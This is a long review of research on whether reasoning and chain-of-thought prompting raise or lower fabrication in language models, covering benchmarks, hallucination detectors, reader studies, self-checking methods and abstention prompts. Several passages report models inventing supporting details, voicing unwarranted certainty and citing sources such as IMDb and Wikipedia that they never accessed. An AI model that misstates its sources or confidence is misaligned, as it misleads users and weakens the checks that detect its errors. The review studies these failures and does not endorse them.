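Turning reasoning on and extending it can have opposite effects on fabrication. When Zhao and colleagues raised GPT-5's reasoning effort from low to high, its fabrication rate on SimpleQA rose by 9 points. That would return it to roughly the 24.5% it had at minimal effort, though with about twice as many correct answers. The rate rose by 12 points for o3-mini and 25 points for GPT-OSS-20B. Accuracy improved little in most of the 14 models they tested.

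Most of the change again comes from models abstaining more or less often. Of GPT-OSS-20B's new false answers, 95% were on questions where it had abstained at low effort. Grok-3 mini's fabrication rate was 4.4 percentage points lower at high effort, and 93% of the false answers that disappeared became abstentions. Telling a model it may abstain can matter more than giving it more time to reason, since Qwen3 8B's fabrication rate exceeded 90% under a prompt that did not invite it to say "I don't know".

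Extra reasoning helped more when the model could look up new information. On 200 difficult research questions, GPT-5 mini with a search tool improved from 41.2% to 53.0% correct as its reasoning effort increased, and its fabrication rate fell from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, the increase in effort used nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens but did not improve accuracy, and the fabrication rate rose by more than 10 percentage points.

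### How writing can help a model recall a fact

Reasoning can help even with a single fact because models often store facts that they fail to produce when asked. To find such facts, Calderon and colleagues gave each model the Wikipedia text leading up to a fact and had it complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. A model might complete a passage about Oasis with the name of the club where the band first played, but get an ordinary question about that concert wrong. The researchers counted a fact as stored if the model usually got it right when given the passage, and as known if it usually got all four ordinary questions about the fact right.

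In the models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of facts that were stored but not known, but less than 20% of those that did not appear to be stored. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, so they had many facts to recover. However, Wikipedia facts are relatively prominent, and a company's customers may ask about much more obscure ones.

Gekhman and colleagues tested two explanations for why reasoning improves recall. One is that a longer response gives the model more computation before it answers, whatever the text says. To test this, they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions built from templates. Real reasoning gave 27.9% and 56.9% in a related comparison, so the filler produced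 most of the gain. Very long filler, however, made results worse. Rows of dots had not helped LaMDA in 2022, so models may need training to use meaningless text this way.

The other explanation is cueing, in which writing related facts helps the model recall the right one. To test it, the team extracted the facts from the model's reasoning, removed any that revealed the answer, and gave the model the rest with reasoning turned off. These facts helped more than meaningless text of similar length.

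For example, the model answered incorrectly when asked directly for the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. The researchers then turned reasoning off and gave the model only the facts that did not reveal the answer, including the first nine kings, and it again named Birendra. With filler text in place of the facts, it named the seventh king.

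Cueing can't recover a fact that the model never stored. For example, Michio Sugeno received the 2010 Rosenblatt Award. A model without that fact can write that the award honours work related to neural networks, list famous researchers in the field, and pick a plausible name such as Geoffrey Hinton, who received the award in 2014. The final answer is still a guess, even though each step before it may be true. Zhao and colleagues prove more generally that accuracy is bounded by the information about the answer in the model's weights.

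Breaking a question into parts could also expose a false premise. A model asked about the plot of a nonexistent novel might first check whether the novel exists and then abstain. The evidence that models do this unprompted is poor. *PhantomBench* (2026), a test about things that do not exist, found that reasoning models abstained more than other models when asked directly whether something existed, but fabricated substantially more on other types of prompt. This suggests that they may be able to check a premise but often fail to do so when it is only implied by the question.

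On *PhantomBench*, GPT-OSS-20B fabricated less at medium reasoning effort than at low effort. It also tended to run out of tokens at medium and high effort, so unfinished replies may explain part of the improvement.

### How an early false step spreads

The steps that help with the Picasso question can also lead to a false answer. If the model writes that Picasso died in 1975, it would naturally go on to name *Wish You Were Here*. Pink Floyd did release that album in 1975, but the answer is false because the model started from the wrong year.

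Gekhman and colleagues looked for this pattern by using a search-enabled model to check the facts in Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning. On SimpleQA Verified, the final answer was correct 41.4% of the time when all the checked facts were true and 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

Hard questions could explain much of this gap, because they make errors more likely in both the reasoning and the answer. The researchers therefore compared reasoning with and without false facts on the same question. They plotted the success rate with false facts against the rate without them and fitted a line, which had a slope of 0.84 on SimpleQA Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions. If false facts lower the success rate, the slope should be below 1. But some of the rates came from as few as ten responses, and random error in the rates without false facts would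 also pull the slope below 1. The result is consistent with errors spreading from the reasoning to the answer but does not firmly establish it.

When asked which country administers Christmas Island, a Qwen3 model in the tests by Wang, Zheng and colleagues correctly answered Australia with reasoning off, but with reasoning on it confused the island with British territories and answered the United Kingdom. The model could evidently produce the right answer, so missing knowledge does not explain the error.

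Zhao and colleagues describe a similar case in which GPT-OSS-20B considered a date at low effort but abstained. At high effort, its reasoning moved from "maybe in 2005" to "fairly sure", supporting the date with invented details, and it gave a false answer. They compare this to confirmation bias. As further evidence, they report that false final answers first appeared 46% of the way through the reasoning at low effort and only 17% of the way through at high effort. However, reasoning at high effort was more than eight times as long. If the reasoning behind these false answers grew by a similar factor, the answers appeared later when measured in tokens.

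Reasoning may also lead a model to invent events between the ones it knows about. *HalluWorld* (2026) tested this with questions about information supplied in the prompt rather than facts recalled from training. Turning on extended thinking in Claude Opus 4.6 lowered its error rate from 3.7% to 1.7% on questions about what it could directly observe, but raised it from 20.1% to 25.2% on questions about causes and effects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the same pattern. The paper suggests that working out consequences gives the model more chances to invent plausible intermediate states.

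### Long answers

A long answer can contain dozens of claims, so its accuracy depends on both the model's knowledge and the number of claims it makes. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) compared reasoning models with related non-reasoning models on six tests of long answers. Precision, the share of claims that are correct, fell from 51.4% for Qwen-2.5-32B to 38.3% for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the same developer. QwQ also gave more detail, so some of the fall may come from attempting more obscure claims. DeepSeek-R1 was also less precise than DeepSeek-V3, but it gave less detail, so extra detail cannot explain its lower precision.

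These figures use claims as the denominator, so they can't be compared directly with a fabrication rate. They also compare different models, which makes them weaker evidence about reasoning than the short-answer tests. Training a model to reason changes its weights, which can affect what it recalls, how much it writes and how readily it abstains, separately from any effect of the reasoning. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) found that the effect on fabrication depended on how developers had trained the model. To isolate the effect of reasoning on long answers, a tester would have to run the same model with and without reasoning and count both false claims and total claims.

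### PersonQA and later models

The best-known evidence that reasoning increases fabrication has this problem too. In April 2025, OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* reported results on PersonQA, an internal test of questions about people. Willison (2025), a programmer who republished the figures on his blog, noted that OpenAI had apparently shared no further details of the test.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Hallucination rate (%) |
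|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47 | 16 |
| o3 | 59 | 33 |
| o4-mini | 36 | 48 |

All three are reasoning models, so the table can't show the effect of adding reasoning. They also differ in size, and Willison quotes OpenAI's explanation that smaller models such as o4-mini know less about the world. OpenAI doesn't make clear whether the rates of correct and false answers are shares of all questions. If they are, o1 gave neither a correct nor a false answer to 37% of questions, compared with 8% for o3. Of the answers they gave, about 25% of o1's and 36% of o3's were false. Answering more questions would therefore explain only part of o3's higher rate of false answers.

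Later models have not continued the trend. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 6,000 difficult questions, with a prompt stating that it was better to abstain than to answer incorrectly. Its main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. The best model in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8 with 36% correct, which implies that it answered about 31% of the questions falsely. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 version without the questions that had become too easy, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 67 with 79% correct, which implies that it answered about 12% falsely.

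The test's own "hallucination rate" is a different measure. It divides false answers by all responses that were not fully correct, so a model can score well by abstaining whenever it lacks the answer. Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rate, 4%, but LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, was close behind with 8%.

Fable 5.2 always reasons, so nobody can turn reasoning off to measure how much of the model's improvement comes from it. Results at different effort settings suggest that additional reasoning contributes little. Between high and maximum effort, accuracy rose from 77% to 79%, while the implied fabrication rate stayed at 12% to 13%.

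## Whether the remaining false answers become harder to notice

Reasoning can lower the fabrication rate, but some false answers remain. A deployer can run a detector, a program that scores each answer for signs of fabrication, and withhold the most suspicious answers. Without a detector, users have to spot the errors themselves. Both detectors and users would catch fewer errors if reasoning made the remaining false answers look more like true ones. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, tested this for detectors and concluded that chain-of-thought prompting reduces errors but weakens the signals that detectors use.

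### How to score a detector

AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen false answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true one. Suppose two false answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and three true ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The false answer scores higher in five of the six pairs, so AUROC is 83%. Random scores would give 50%. AUROC doesn't depend on how many answers are false, so a prompt can raise accuracy and lower AUROC at the same time.

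The simplest detectors flag an answer as suspicious if the model gave it a low probability. On a multiple-choice question, entropy, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the options. Four equally likely options give an entropy of 2 bits, while 97% on one option and 1% on each of the other three gives about 0.24 bits. Low entropy means the model puts most of its probability on one option, which may still be wrong.

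### More accurate answers, less informative confidence

Cheng and colleagues began by running Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B on three multiple-choice tests, including MMLU, which covers many academic subjects. The models either answered directly or first wrote up to 512 tokens of reasoning under one of three prompts. The first prompt was "Think about it step by step." The second, least-to-most prompting, asked which subproblems had to be solved first. The third, minimum reasoning path prompting, told the model to fit as many basic operations as possible into each step. The table shows the MMLU results for Llama 3.1 8B, with entropy multiplied by 100.

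| Prompt | Accuracy (%) | Entropy | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 80.79 | 46.94 | 79.97 |
| Least-to-most | 85.67 | 36.31 | 78.62 |
| Step by step | 91.57 | 21.39 | 76.07 |
| Minimum reasoning path | 93.99 | 15.56 | 72.54 |

Prompts that raised accuracy more also lowered AUROC more. These accuracies look very high for a model with 8 billion weights, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the exact figures. DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B, a reasoning model that Cheng and colleagues ran with its reasoning turned off for the direct answers, showed the same trade-off. Every reasoning prompt lowered AUROC for the Llama and DeepSeek models on all three tests.

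AUROC can fall without any particular error becoming harder to detect. If reasoning corrects the answers the model was unsure about, the remaining errors are the confident ones, which were always hard to detect. But Cheng and colleagues also looked at questions the DeepSeek model got wrong after reasoning. Its wrong answers tended to have lower probabilities without reasoning, but with reasoning their probabilities were about as high as those of its answers in general.

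### Accuracy on factual questions

The main experiment added Llama 3.1 70B and had the models answer questions in their own words and summarise news articles. The questions came from TriviaQA, HaluEval and PopQA, which includes many about obscure people and things. Cheng and colleagues graded each reply against the reference answer in two ways, by matching the text and by comparing the meaning. The table gives Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy in percent.

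| Test and grading | Direct | Step by step | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, text | 30.31 | 35.05 | 33.57 |
| PopQA, meaning | 48.58 | 65.30 | 46.79 |
| HaluEval, text | 30.26 | 36.59 | 36.98 |
| HaluEval, meaning | 39.89 | 77.37 | 38.86 |
| TriviaQA, text | 79.41 | 81.60 | 80.02 |
| TriviaQA, meaning | 85.61 | 85.17 | 85.63 |

The step-by-step prompt improved PopQA accuracy by 17 points when replies were graded by meaning and by 5 when they were graded by text matching. On TriviaQA, accuracy hardly changed when graded by meaning. The HaluEval results suggest that the larger gains are partly an artefact of grading. There, the step-by-step and least-to-most prompts scored almost the same under text matching but 39 points apart when graded by meaning. A real difference in knowledge would probably appear under both methods, so the form of the replies may have affected the grades for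 meaning. In a check of 150 replies, automatic and human grades correlated at only 0.66 to 0.69. The text-matching gains of 2 to 6 points are the safer estimate.

These figures also don't give a fabrication rate, because they don't separate false answers from abstentions. The step-by-step prompt did not reduce false answers everywhere. On TruthfulQA, where a fine-tuned model graded the answers for truthfulness, it lowered the DeepSeek model's score from 56% to 21% and left the Llama model's at 66%.

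### Which detectors held up best

Cheng and colleagues tested eight detectors. Some compare several sampled answers to the same question, some use the model's internal states, and some have the model evaluate itself. The table shows how often a reasoning prompt lowered a detector's AUROC across the four models, four tests (TruthfulQA is separate) and two grading methods.

| Detector | What it uses | AUROC fell |
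|---|---|---|
| Attention score | Where the model's attention goes within one reply | 41 of 96 |
| EigenScore | How much 15 sampled answers differ in the model's internal states | 48 of 96 |
| Hidden score | Internal states during one reply | 53 of 96 |
| SelfCheckGPT-NLI | Whether 20 sampled answers contradict the reply | 56 of 96 |
| Perplexity | How unlikely the model found its own words | 64 of 96 |
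| Sharpness | How concentrated the internal activity is | 68 of 96 |
| SelfCheckGPT-Prompt | The model's judgement of whether sampled answers support the reply | 68 of 96 |
| Verbalised certainty | The confidence that the model states | 42 of 54 |

The paper reports a fall in 440 of 768 cases, or 57%. Its detailed tables contain only 726 comparisons, because they omit verbalised certainty for the DeepSeek model and for the summaries, so the share is closer to 61%. If reasoning had no effect, random variation would produce a fall about half the time, so EigenScore's even split is consistent with no overall harm. Verbalised certainty clearly got worse.

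Cheng and colleagues conclude that detectors based on consistency between answers are the most robust. EigenScore's results fit that conclusion, but the AUROC of SelfCheckGPT-NLI, another consistency-based detector, fell more often than those of two detectors that read a single reply. The number of falls is also a poor guide to which detector to use, because a detector can get worse and still be far more useful than one that improved. On TriviaQA graded by text, for example, the step-by-step prompt raised the attention score's AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B from 55% to 57% and lowered SelfCheckGPT-NLI's from 82% to 78%.

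The tables probably understate the problem for detectors that perform close to chance. No AUROC in the tables is below 50%, even where a detector's scores correlate with correctness in opposite directions for different models. The researchers apparently reversed a detector's scores whenever it did worse than chance. Someone deploying the detector would need a set of graded answers to know when to reverse its scores.

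A TriviaQA question about Walter Matthau's first film shows why sampling can help. Under the least-to-most prompt, a model supported a wrong answer with "Based on reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia", and its stated certainty rose from 0.2 to 1.0. But when Cheng and colleagues sampled more answers, 3 of 15 in one set and 1 of 20 in another correctly named *The Kentuckian*. That disagreement was a warning sign missing from the confident reply, but finding it required generating many more answers.

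### Why reasoning makes wrong answers look certain

Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, offer an explanation based on models that answer questions about images. By the time a model gives its final answer, its reasoning has usually settled on one. The probability the model assigns to that answer then mostly measures whether it agrees with the reasoning, even if the reasoning is wrong. In one example, a model gave a length as 3 inches instead of 2, and its confidence in the wrong figure rose as the reasoning converged on it. Across their tests, chain-of-thought prompting made token probabilities worse at ranking answers, while agreement between ten sampled answers remained reliable.

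Reasoning models show the same effect more strongly. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, tested more than 50 models on tasks such as matrix multiplication, where a program can check every part of the answer. Chain-of-thought prompting made uncertainty scores slightly worse at ranking right parts against wrong ones, and training to reason made them considerably worse. *When Thinking Hurts* (2026) found that the entropy of the answer had an AUROC of 0.899 for one image model but only 0.492 for its reasoning version. The entropy of the reasoning had an AUROC of 0.786, so a detector may work better on the reasoning steps than on the final answer.

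Some kinds of reasoning can improve a model's stated confidence. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave three ordinary models examples of reasoning that considered alternatives and reversed earlier conclusions. On TriviaQA, this raised the AUROC of their stated confidence from 0.63–0.71 to 0.78–0.80. The models' usual step-by-step reasoning had no such benefit, and on another factual test their stated confidence was more accurate before reasoning than after it. This helps reconcile the result with the findings of Cheng and colleagues, whose prompts never asked models to consider alternative answers.

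### Whether fewer errors outweigh weaker detection

A deployer cares less about AUROC than about how many false answers reach users. If a model answers a fraction e of questions wrongly and the detector catches a fraction d of those wrong answers, users receive false answers to a fraction e(1 − d) of all questions. Chain-of-thought prompting helps only if it lowers this fraction.

AUROC alone doesn't determine d, because a deployer can catch more false answers by withholding more true ones. This example assumes that the deployer withholds 10% of true answers and that the scores of true and false answers follow bell curves of equal width. Then

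d = Φ(√2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC) − 1.28)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The error rates and AUROCs are Cheng and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1 8B, with perplexity as the detector on the factual tests. Each cell gives the figure for the direct prompt, then the step-by-step prompt, and the counts are per 1,000 questions.

| Test and grading | Wrong answers | Share caught | Wrong answers that reach the user |
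|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 192 → 84 | 46% → 39% | 103 → 51 |
| PopQA, meaning | 514 → 347 | 32% → 24% | 349 → 263 |
| PopQA, text | 697 → 650 | 38% → 34% | 434 → 431 |
| TriviaQA, text | 206 → 184 | 38% → 29% | 127 → 130 |
| TriviaQA, meaning | 144 → 148 | 45% → 37% | 79 → 93 |

On MMLU, chain-of-thought prompting clearly reduces the number of wrong answers that reach the user. Even if the detector caught none of them, 84 would get through, compared with 103 under the direct prompt. On the factual questions graded by text, weaker detection cancels almost all of the benefit or slightly outweighs it. When accuracy doesn't improve, as on TriviaQA graded by meaning, the user sees more wrong answers.

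Welch and colleagues measured nearly the same quantity, the chance that an answer is both accepted and wrong, averaged over all detector cut-offs. With probability-based detectors, chain-of-thought prompting lowered this chance on the two tests that required the most reasoning. The detectors' ranking of answers got worse, but accuracy rose enough to compensate.

Letting the detector reason does not reliably help. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) tested models that classify text as unsafe, or as unsupported by a source document. Reasoning generally improved their accuracy but made them worse at detection when false alarms had to be rare. With false alarms limited to 1% of harmless texts, a safety classifier caught 40.0% of unsafe texts without reasoning and 13.8% with it. Combining the scores from both modes kept most of the advantages of each.

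### What readers notice

Many deployers have no detector, so their users have to notice the errors. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studied how well people do this with written reasoning about moral questions. Each of 800 online workers saw an image, a short description of a situation, and a model's reasoning and verdict on whether the conduct was acceptable. The reasoning was either sound or had one planted flaw, and half of the verdicts contradicted the benchmark's label. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

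| Reasoning | Reported an error (%) | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5 | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Step missing | 39.4 | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0 | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3 | 3.38 | 2.22 |

A third of the participants who were shown an invented detail missed it, even though the researchers asked them directly about errors. For all the flawed reasoning combined, participants who missed the flaw gave an average trust rating of 3.12, close to the rating for sound reasoning, while those who noticed it gave 1.99.

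People seem to have judged the reasoning partly by its verdict. When the reasoning contained an invented detail, they reported an error in 78% of cases if the verdict contradicted the benchmark, but in only 51% if the verdict matched. They also wrongly reported errors in sound reasoning more often when the verdict contradicted the benchmark (27% against 4%). Someone who asks a factual question often doesn't know the answer, so a wrong answer is less likely to make them look closer. Participants could also check an invented detail against the image, whereas someone who reads a false birthday has nothing on the screen to check it against. Readers may therefore catch fewer fabrications in factual answers, though the study did not test this.

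Confident wording made people less likely to report errors. They reported errors in 50.4% of cases when the reasoning used words such as "might", and in 40.5% when it used words such as "definitely", while trust barely changed. These averages appear to include cases where the reasoning was sound, so part of the drop may be fewer false alarms. The study also had no group that saw a verdict without reasoning, so it can't show whether written steps make people more or less careful than a bare answer would.

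Park and colleagues also tested whether a prompt could reduce flaws in GPT-5.2's reasoning. A model judge found an error in 23.0% of the responses to the original prompt. A stricter prompt, which told GPT-5.2 to use only visible or stated information and to admit uncertainty, lowered the rate to 19.0%. Merely paraphrasing the original prompt raised it to 26.0%.

These differences are too small to establish whether the stricter prompt worked. Each prompt covered only 50 scenarios, so a rate of 23% has a standard error of about 6 points. (The rates of 23.0% and 19.0% also aren't whole numbers of responses out of 50, which the paper doesn't explain.) More seriously, the same judging prompt reported errors in 20% of reasoning that people had verified as sound, so most of the errors it found in GPT-5.2's responses could be false alarms.

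### What the written steps reveal about an answer

A plausible derivation is weak evidence of how a model reached its answer, although a reader may assume that the steps shown produced it. For many factual questions, the model could have given the same answer without them. When Yoon and colleagues stopped a 32-billion-weight reasoning model before it wrote any reasoning, it still answered 69.7% of TriviaQA questions correctly, compared with 72.7% with its full reasoning. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, meaningless filler text produced most of the gain in accuracy that real reasoning did. Neither result shows that models ignore their reasoning, and answers to questions that combine several facts often depend on it.

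The reasoning steps can also misdescribe where an answer came from. The model that cited IMDb and Wikipedia for Matthau's first film had no access to either during the test. Readers should treat such a citation as another unsupported claim until the model supplies a source they can open.

Written steps give a reader more claims to check, and a false claim is a reason to doubt the answer. But in Gekhman and colleagues' results for SimpleQA Verified, more than half of the final answers were not correct even when every checked fact in the reasoning was true, so checking the steps can't replace checking the answer.

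## Prompts that ask the model to check its answer or decline

Since readers miss many fabrications, a deployer might ask the model to catch them before anyone reads the answer. A chain-of-thought prompt calls for steps but doesn't instruct the model to test them or tell it what to do when it lacks the answer. Deployers can address these gaps with two other kinds of structured prompt, a self-checking prompt that instructs the model to examine and revise a draft, and an abstention instruction to decline when it is unsure or lacks evidence.

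### Chain-of-Verification

*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) introduced a self-checking method that later studies often use for comparison. The same model carries out all four steps of the method, without search or other tools. The paper's example is a request for politicians born in New York.

1. **Draft.** The model answers as usual. Its list starts with Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg.
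2. **Write checking questions.** The model reads the draft and writes questions that test its claims, such as where Clinton was born.
3. **Answer the questions separately.** The model answers Chicago for Clinton, Queens in New York for Trump, and Boston for Bloomberg.
4. **Revise.** The model receives the request, the draft and the checks, and writes a new list. This one starts with Trump and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

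The method depends on the model answering checking questions more accurately than it writes its draft. When Llama 65B, an open Meta model, listed people with a given profession and birthplace, only about 17% of the names were correct. But it answered about 70% of the checking questions about individual names correctly, so it often had the information needed to reject a wrong name.

The table shows the percentage of stated items or facts that were correct, which is not the same as a fabrication rate.

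| Task | Draft only | Checks answered with the draft in view | Checks answered without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People by profession and birthplace | 17 | 29 | 32 |
| Wikipedia categories | 12 | 15 | 22 |
| Questions with several answers | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| Biographies | 55.9 | 60.8 | 63.7 |

For biographies, an extra prompt that compared each check with the draft raised the share of correct facts to 71.4%. The average biography also shrank from 16.6 facts to 12.3, with roughly 3.5 false facts instead of 7.3 and 8.8 correct ones instead of 9.3, which is a good trade-off. The trade-off was worse for lists of people. The most precise version cut wrong names per question from 2.95 to 0.68, but it also cut correct names by more than a third, from 0.59 to 0.38.

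Chain-of-thought prompting did not help on the same tasks. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt for Llama 2 70B Chat lowered the share of correct names from 12% to 8% on the lists of people and barely changed the results on the biographies. Dhuliawala and colleagues used a different model for this test, so these results don't allow a direct comparison of the two methods.

### Why the draft should stay out of view

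When a model checks its draft by answering questions about it, it can copy errors from the draft if the draft is still in the prompt, because models tend to repeat text they have already produced. For example, if the draft gives a false birthplace, the model is more likely to give the same one when asked where the person was born. Removing the draft from the prompt prevents this copying, but the model may still repeat the error if it learned the wrong birthplace in training.

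A checking question can also state the claim it is meant to test, as in "Was Bloomberg born in New York?" An open question, such as "Where was Bloomberg born?", avoids this. On the Wikipedia categories, 22% of items were correct with open questions and 19% with yes-or-no questions. Dhuliawala and colleagues also observed that ChatGPT tended to agree with the claim in a yes-or-no question whether or not it was true.

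A deployer therefore needs to send the checking questions as separate requests, because a single prompt that lists all four steps keeps the draft in the model's context. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), a benchmark of self-correction, includes a version of the method with an instruction not to let previous responses influence the answer. Removing the draft is a stronger safeguard than this instruction, because the model then has no draft to copy.

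In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) found a smaller benefit in newer models. They tested eight open models on mathematics, science and commonsense problems. The models caught 55% of wrong answers when they checked with the full response in view, and 59% when they answered separate questions without seeing it. They accepted the same share of correct answers either way. Only the second method required the models to write questions, so hiding the response may not explain the whole difference.

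### When checking fails to correct

A check has to find the error, and the model then has to replace it with the right answer. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, express this as a formula. Let e be the share of attempted answers that are wrong before checking, d the share of wrong answers that the check flags, r the share of those that the revision corrects, and b the share of correct answers that the process makes wrong. The new error rate is

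e(1 − dr) + (1 − e)b

Polat and colleagues asked four models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, about chemical compounds and materials. Errors in molecular formulas fell from 22% to 4% when a program checked the model's claims against databases and supplied the correct value for each claim it flagged. With the measured values of d = 0.82 and r = 0.97, the error-rate formula predicts about 4.5%, ignoring correct answers that the process made wrong.

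Without the databases, self-checking did not help. Asking the models to criticise their own answers changed the error rate for molecular formulas by at most one percentage point. For formation energies, it raised the error rate from 31% to 38%, because it corrected 35 answers but changed 55 correct answers to wrong ones. Chain-of-Verification without tools also brought no improvement. Checking can't supply a formula that the model never learned, so r is close to zero for such compounds, even when the model detects its errors well.

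Even when r is above zero, checking can harm an accurate model because there are more correct answers to break. Samanta and colleagues tested their own method, in which the model looks for its first faulty step and resumes from there. It corrected 10.8% of initially wrong answers and broke 3.9% of initially correct ones. The gains and losses balance when 0.108e = 0.039(1 − e), or when e is about 27%. If those rates held for every model, checking would help only models with an initial error rate above that.

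Over repeated checks, the models rejected a growing share of the correct answers still under review. Selection probably explains part of this increase, because correct answers that pass a check leave the process and later rounds contain the ones the model is most likely to reject.

*When to Rethink* (2026) reports that changing only the checking prompt clearly affected how well models checked their answers to questions about images. Having a model write more checking questions did not necessarily help and could introduce further errors. A self-checking prompt may therefore reduce fabrication while adding a new source of prompt sensitivity.

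### Checking learned in training

Developers can also train a model to check its answers, but this changes its weights, so it is not a deployment-side intervention. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that such training made even small models much better at judging their own solutions. In *Do I Really Know?* (2026), Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues applied the idea to factual questions with a method called VeriFY.

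Each VeriFY training example starts with the model's answer to a trivia question. A larger model then writes a checking question that tests the same fact another way, such as by rephrasing it or asking about something it implies. The original model answers the checking question without seeing its first answer, then answers the trivia question again with the checking question and its answer in context. The example ends with the answer if a judge finds that the first and last answers agree, and with an abstention if they disagree. Unlike Chain-of-Verification, VeriFY doesn't require the model to find the right answer after discovering a problem.

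The training examples contain some false answers, and ordinary training would teach the model to produce them. Altinisik and colleagues therefore kept the false answers in the model's input but excluded them from the text it is trained to generate.

They compared VeriFY with a check at run time, in which the model samples several answers and abstains if they disagree. The table gives shares of all questions from TriviaQA, which also supplied the training questions. The VeriFY figures are for the version that trains the model to write only what follows the last false answer.

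| Model | Method | Correct (%) | False (%) | Abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Unchanged | 77.0 | 22.0 | 0.9 |
| | Run-time check | 74.0 | 11.3 | 14.6 |
| | VeriFY | 74.7 | 10.0 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Unchanged | 79.9 | 14.8 | 5.3 |
| | Run-time check | 58.4 | 2.1 | 39.5 |
| | VeriFY | 75.8 | 9.7 | 14.5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Unchanged | 55.5 | 40.5 | 4.0 |
| | Run-time check | 14.8 | 1.7 | 83.4 |
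| | VeriFY | 52.2 | 19.1 | 28.7 |

For Gemma 2 9B, the two methods performed almost equally well. For the other two models, the run-time check left far fewer false answers but also withheld many more correct ones. Altinisik and colleagues observed that the smaller Qwen and Llama models often failed to judge whether answers agreed, and suggested that a stronger judge may be necessary. Some of VeriFY's advantage might therefore disappear if a deployer used a better model to judge agreement.

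They conclude that a model has to learn during training to reason about uncertainty, and that prompts at run time can't replace this. The evidence for the second claim is weak. The prompts they tested were meant to unsettle the model by inserting an unrelated question and answer before the real question. They did not test prompts that ask the model to check a claim, and they did not compare VeriFY with Chain-of-Verification.

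Training also has limits. On HotpotQA, which VeriFY did not use for training, the share of Gemma 2 9B's attempted answers that were correct rose from 44.2% to 54.3%, so nearly half were still false. Training examples did not transfer well between model families. After training on examples produced by Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B abstained on only 1.5% of TriviaQA questions.

### Telling the model to abstain

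Telling a model to abstain is much simpler than either kind of checking. *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) tested a system prompt that told models to abstain when the evidence was insufficient. The test had 50 items, ten of each of five kinds: answerable questions, questions without the necessary evidence, questions with conflicting sources, questions with related but unhelpful text, and unanswerable questions that pressed for a confident answer.

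| Model | Fabrication rate without instruction (%) | With instruction (%) | Needless abstentions on answerable items |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 38 | 0 | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0 | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 | 6 | 0 of 10 |

The direction of the effect is clear, but the test is too small to give reliable rates. The 10% rate of needless abstention for the two larger models comes from one question in ten, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The mix of questions also favours abstention, which was the right response to 40 of the 50, so a program that always abstained would have fabricated nothing and scored 80% for accuracy.

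All three are OpenAI models from 2024 or earlier, and Hintsanen did not vary the wording of the instruction. A second test used 100 TruthfulQA questions with no supporting text. It counted every answer as a fabrication, even a true one, so it measured how well the models followed the instruction more than how truthful they were. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini abstained on all 100 questions, but GPT-3.5 Turbo abstained on only 62.

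Hintsanen also tried a program that blocked an answer if repeated or reworded requests gave different results, or if the answer had little overlap with the supplied text. When the sources conflicted, the program let through 70% of the two larger models' answers. These models picked one source and used it each time, so their answers looked consistent and well supported. Combining the program with the instruction took about 22 requests per question and did no better than the instruction alone for either model.

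### Questions that nobody can answer

A model may lack a fact that people know, or the question may have no definite answer. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) studied mainly the second problem in *AbstentionBench*, testing 20 models on 20 datasets. Some questions have false premises, unknown answers or missing details. For example, a user gives a dog's prescribed dose per kilogram and asks how much to give her, but doesn't state her weight.

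Their main measure is how often the model abstained on questions that called for it. They counted a response as abstention if the model said "I don't know", expressed uncertainty or pointed out what was missing. An 8-billion-parameter model judged the responses and matched human labels 88% of the time.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that training two models to reason reduced their abstention by 24% on average. The reasoning models often invented information that was missing from the questions. Letting one of them, s1.1 32B, reason for longer made it more accurate on answerable questions, but did not improve its abstention and sometimes made it worse.

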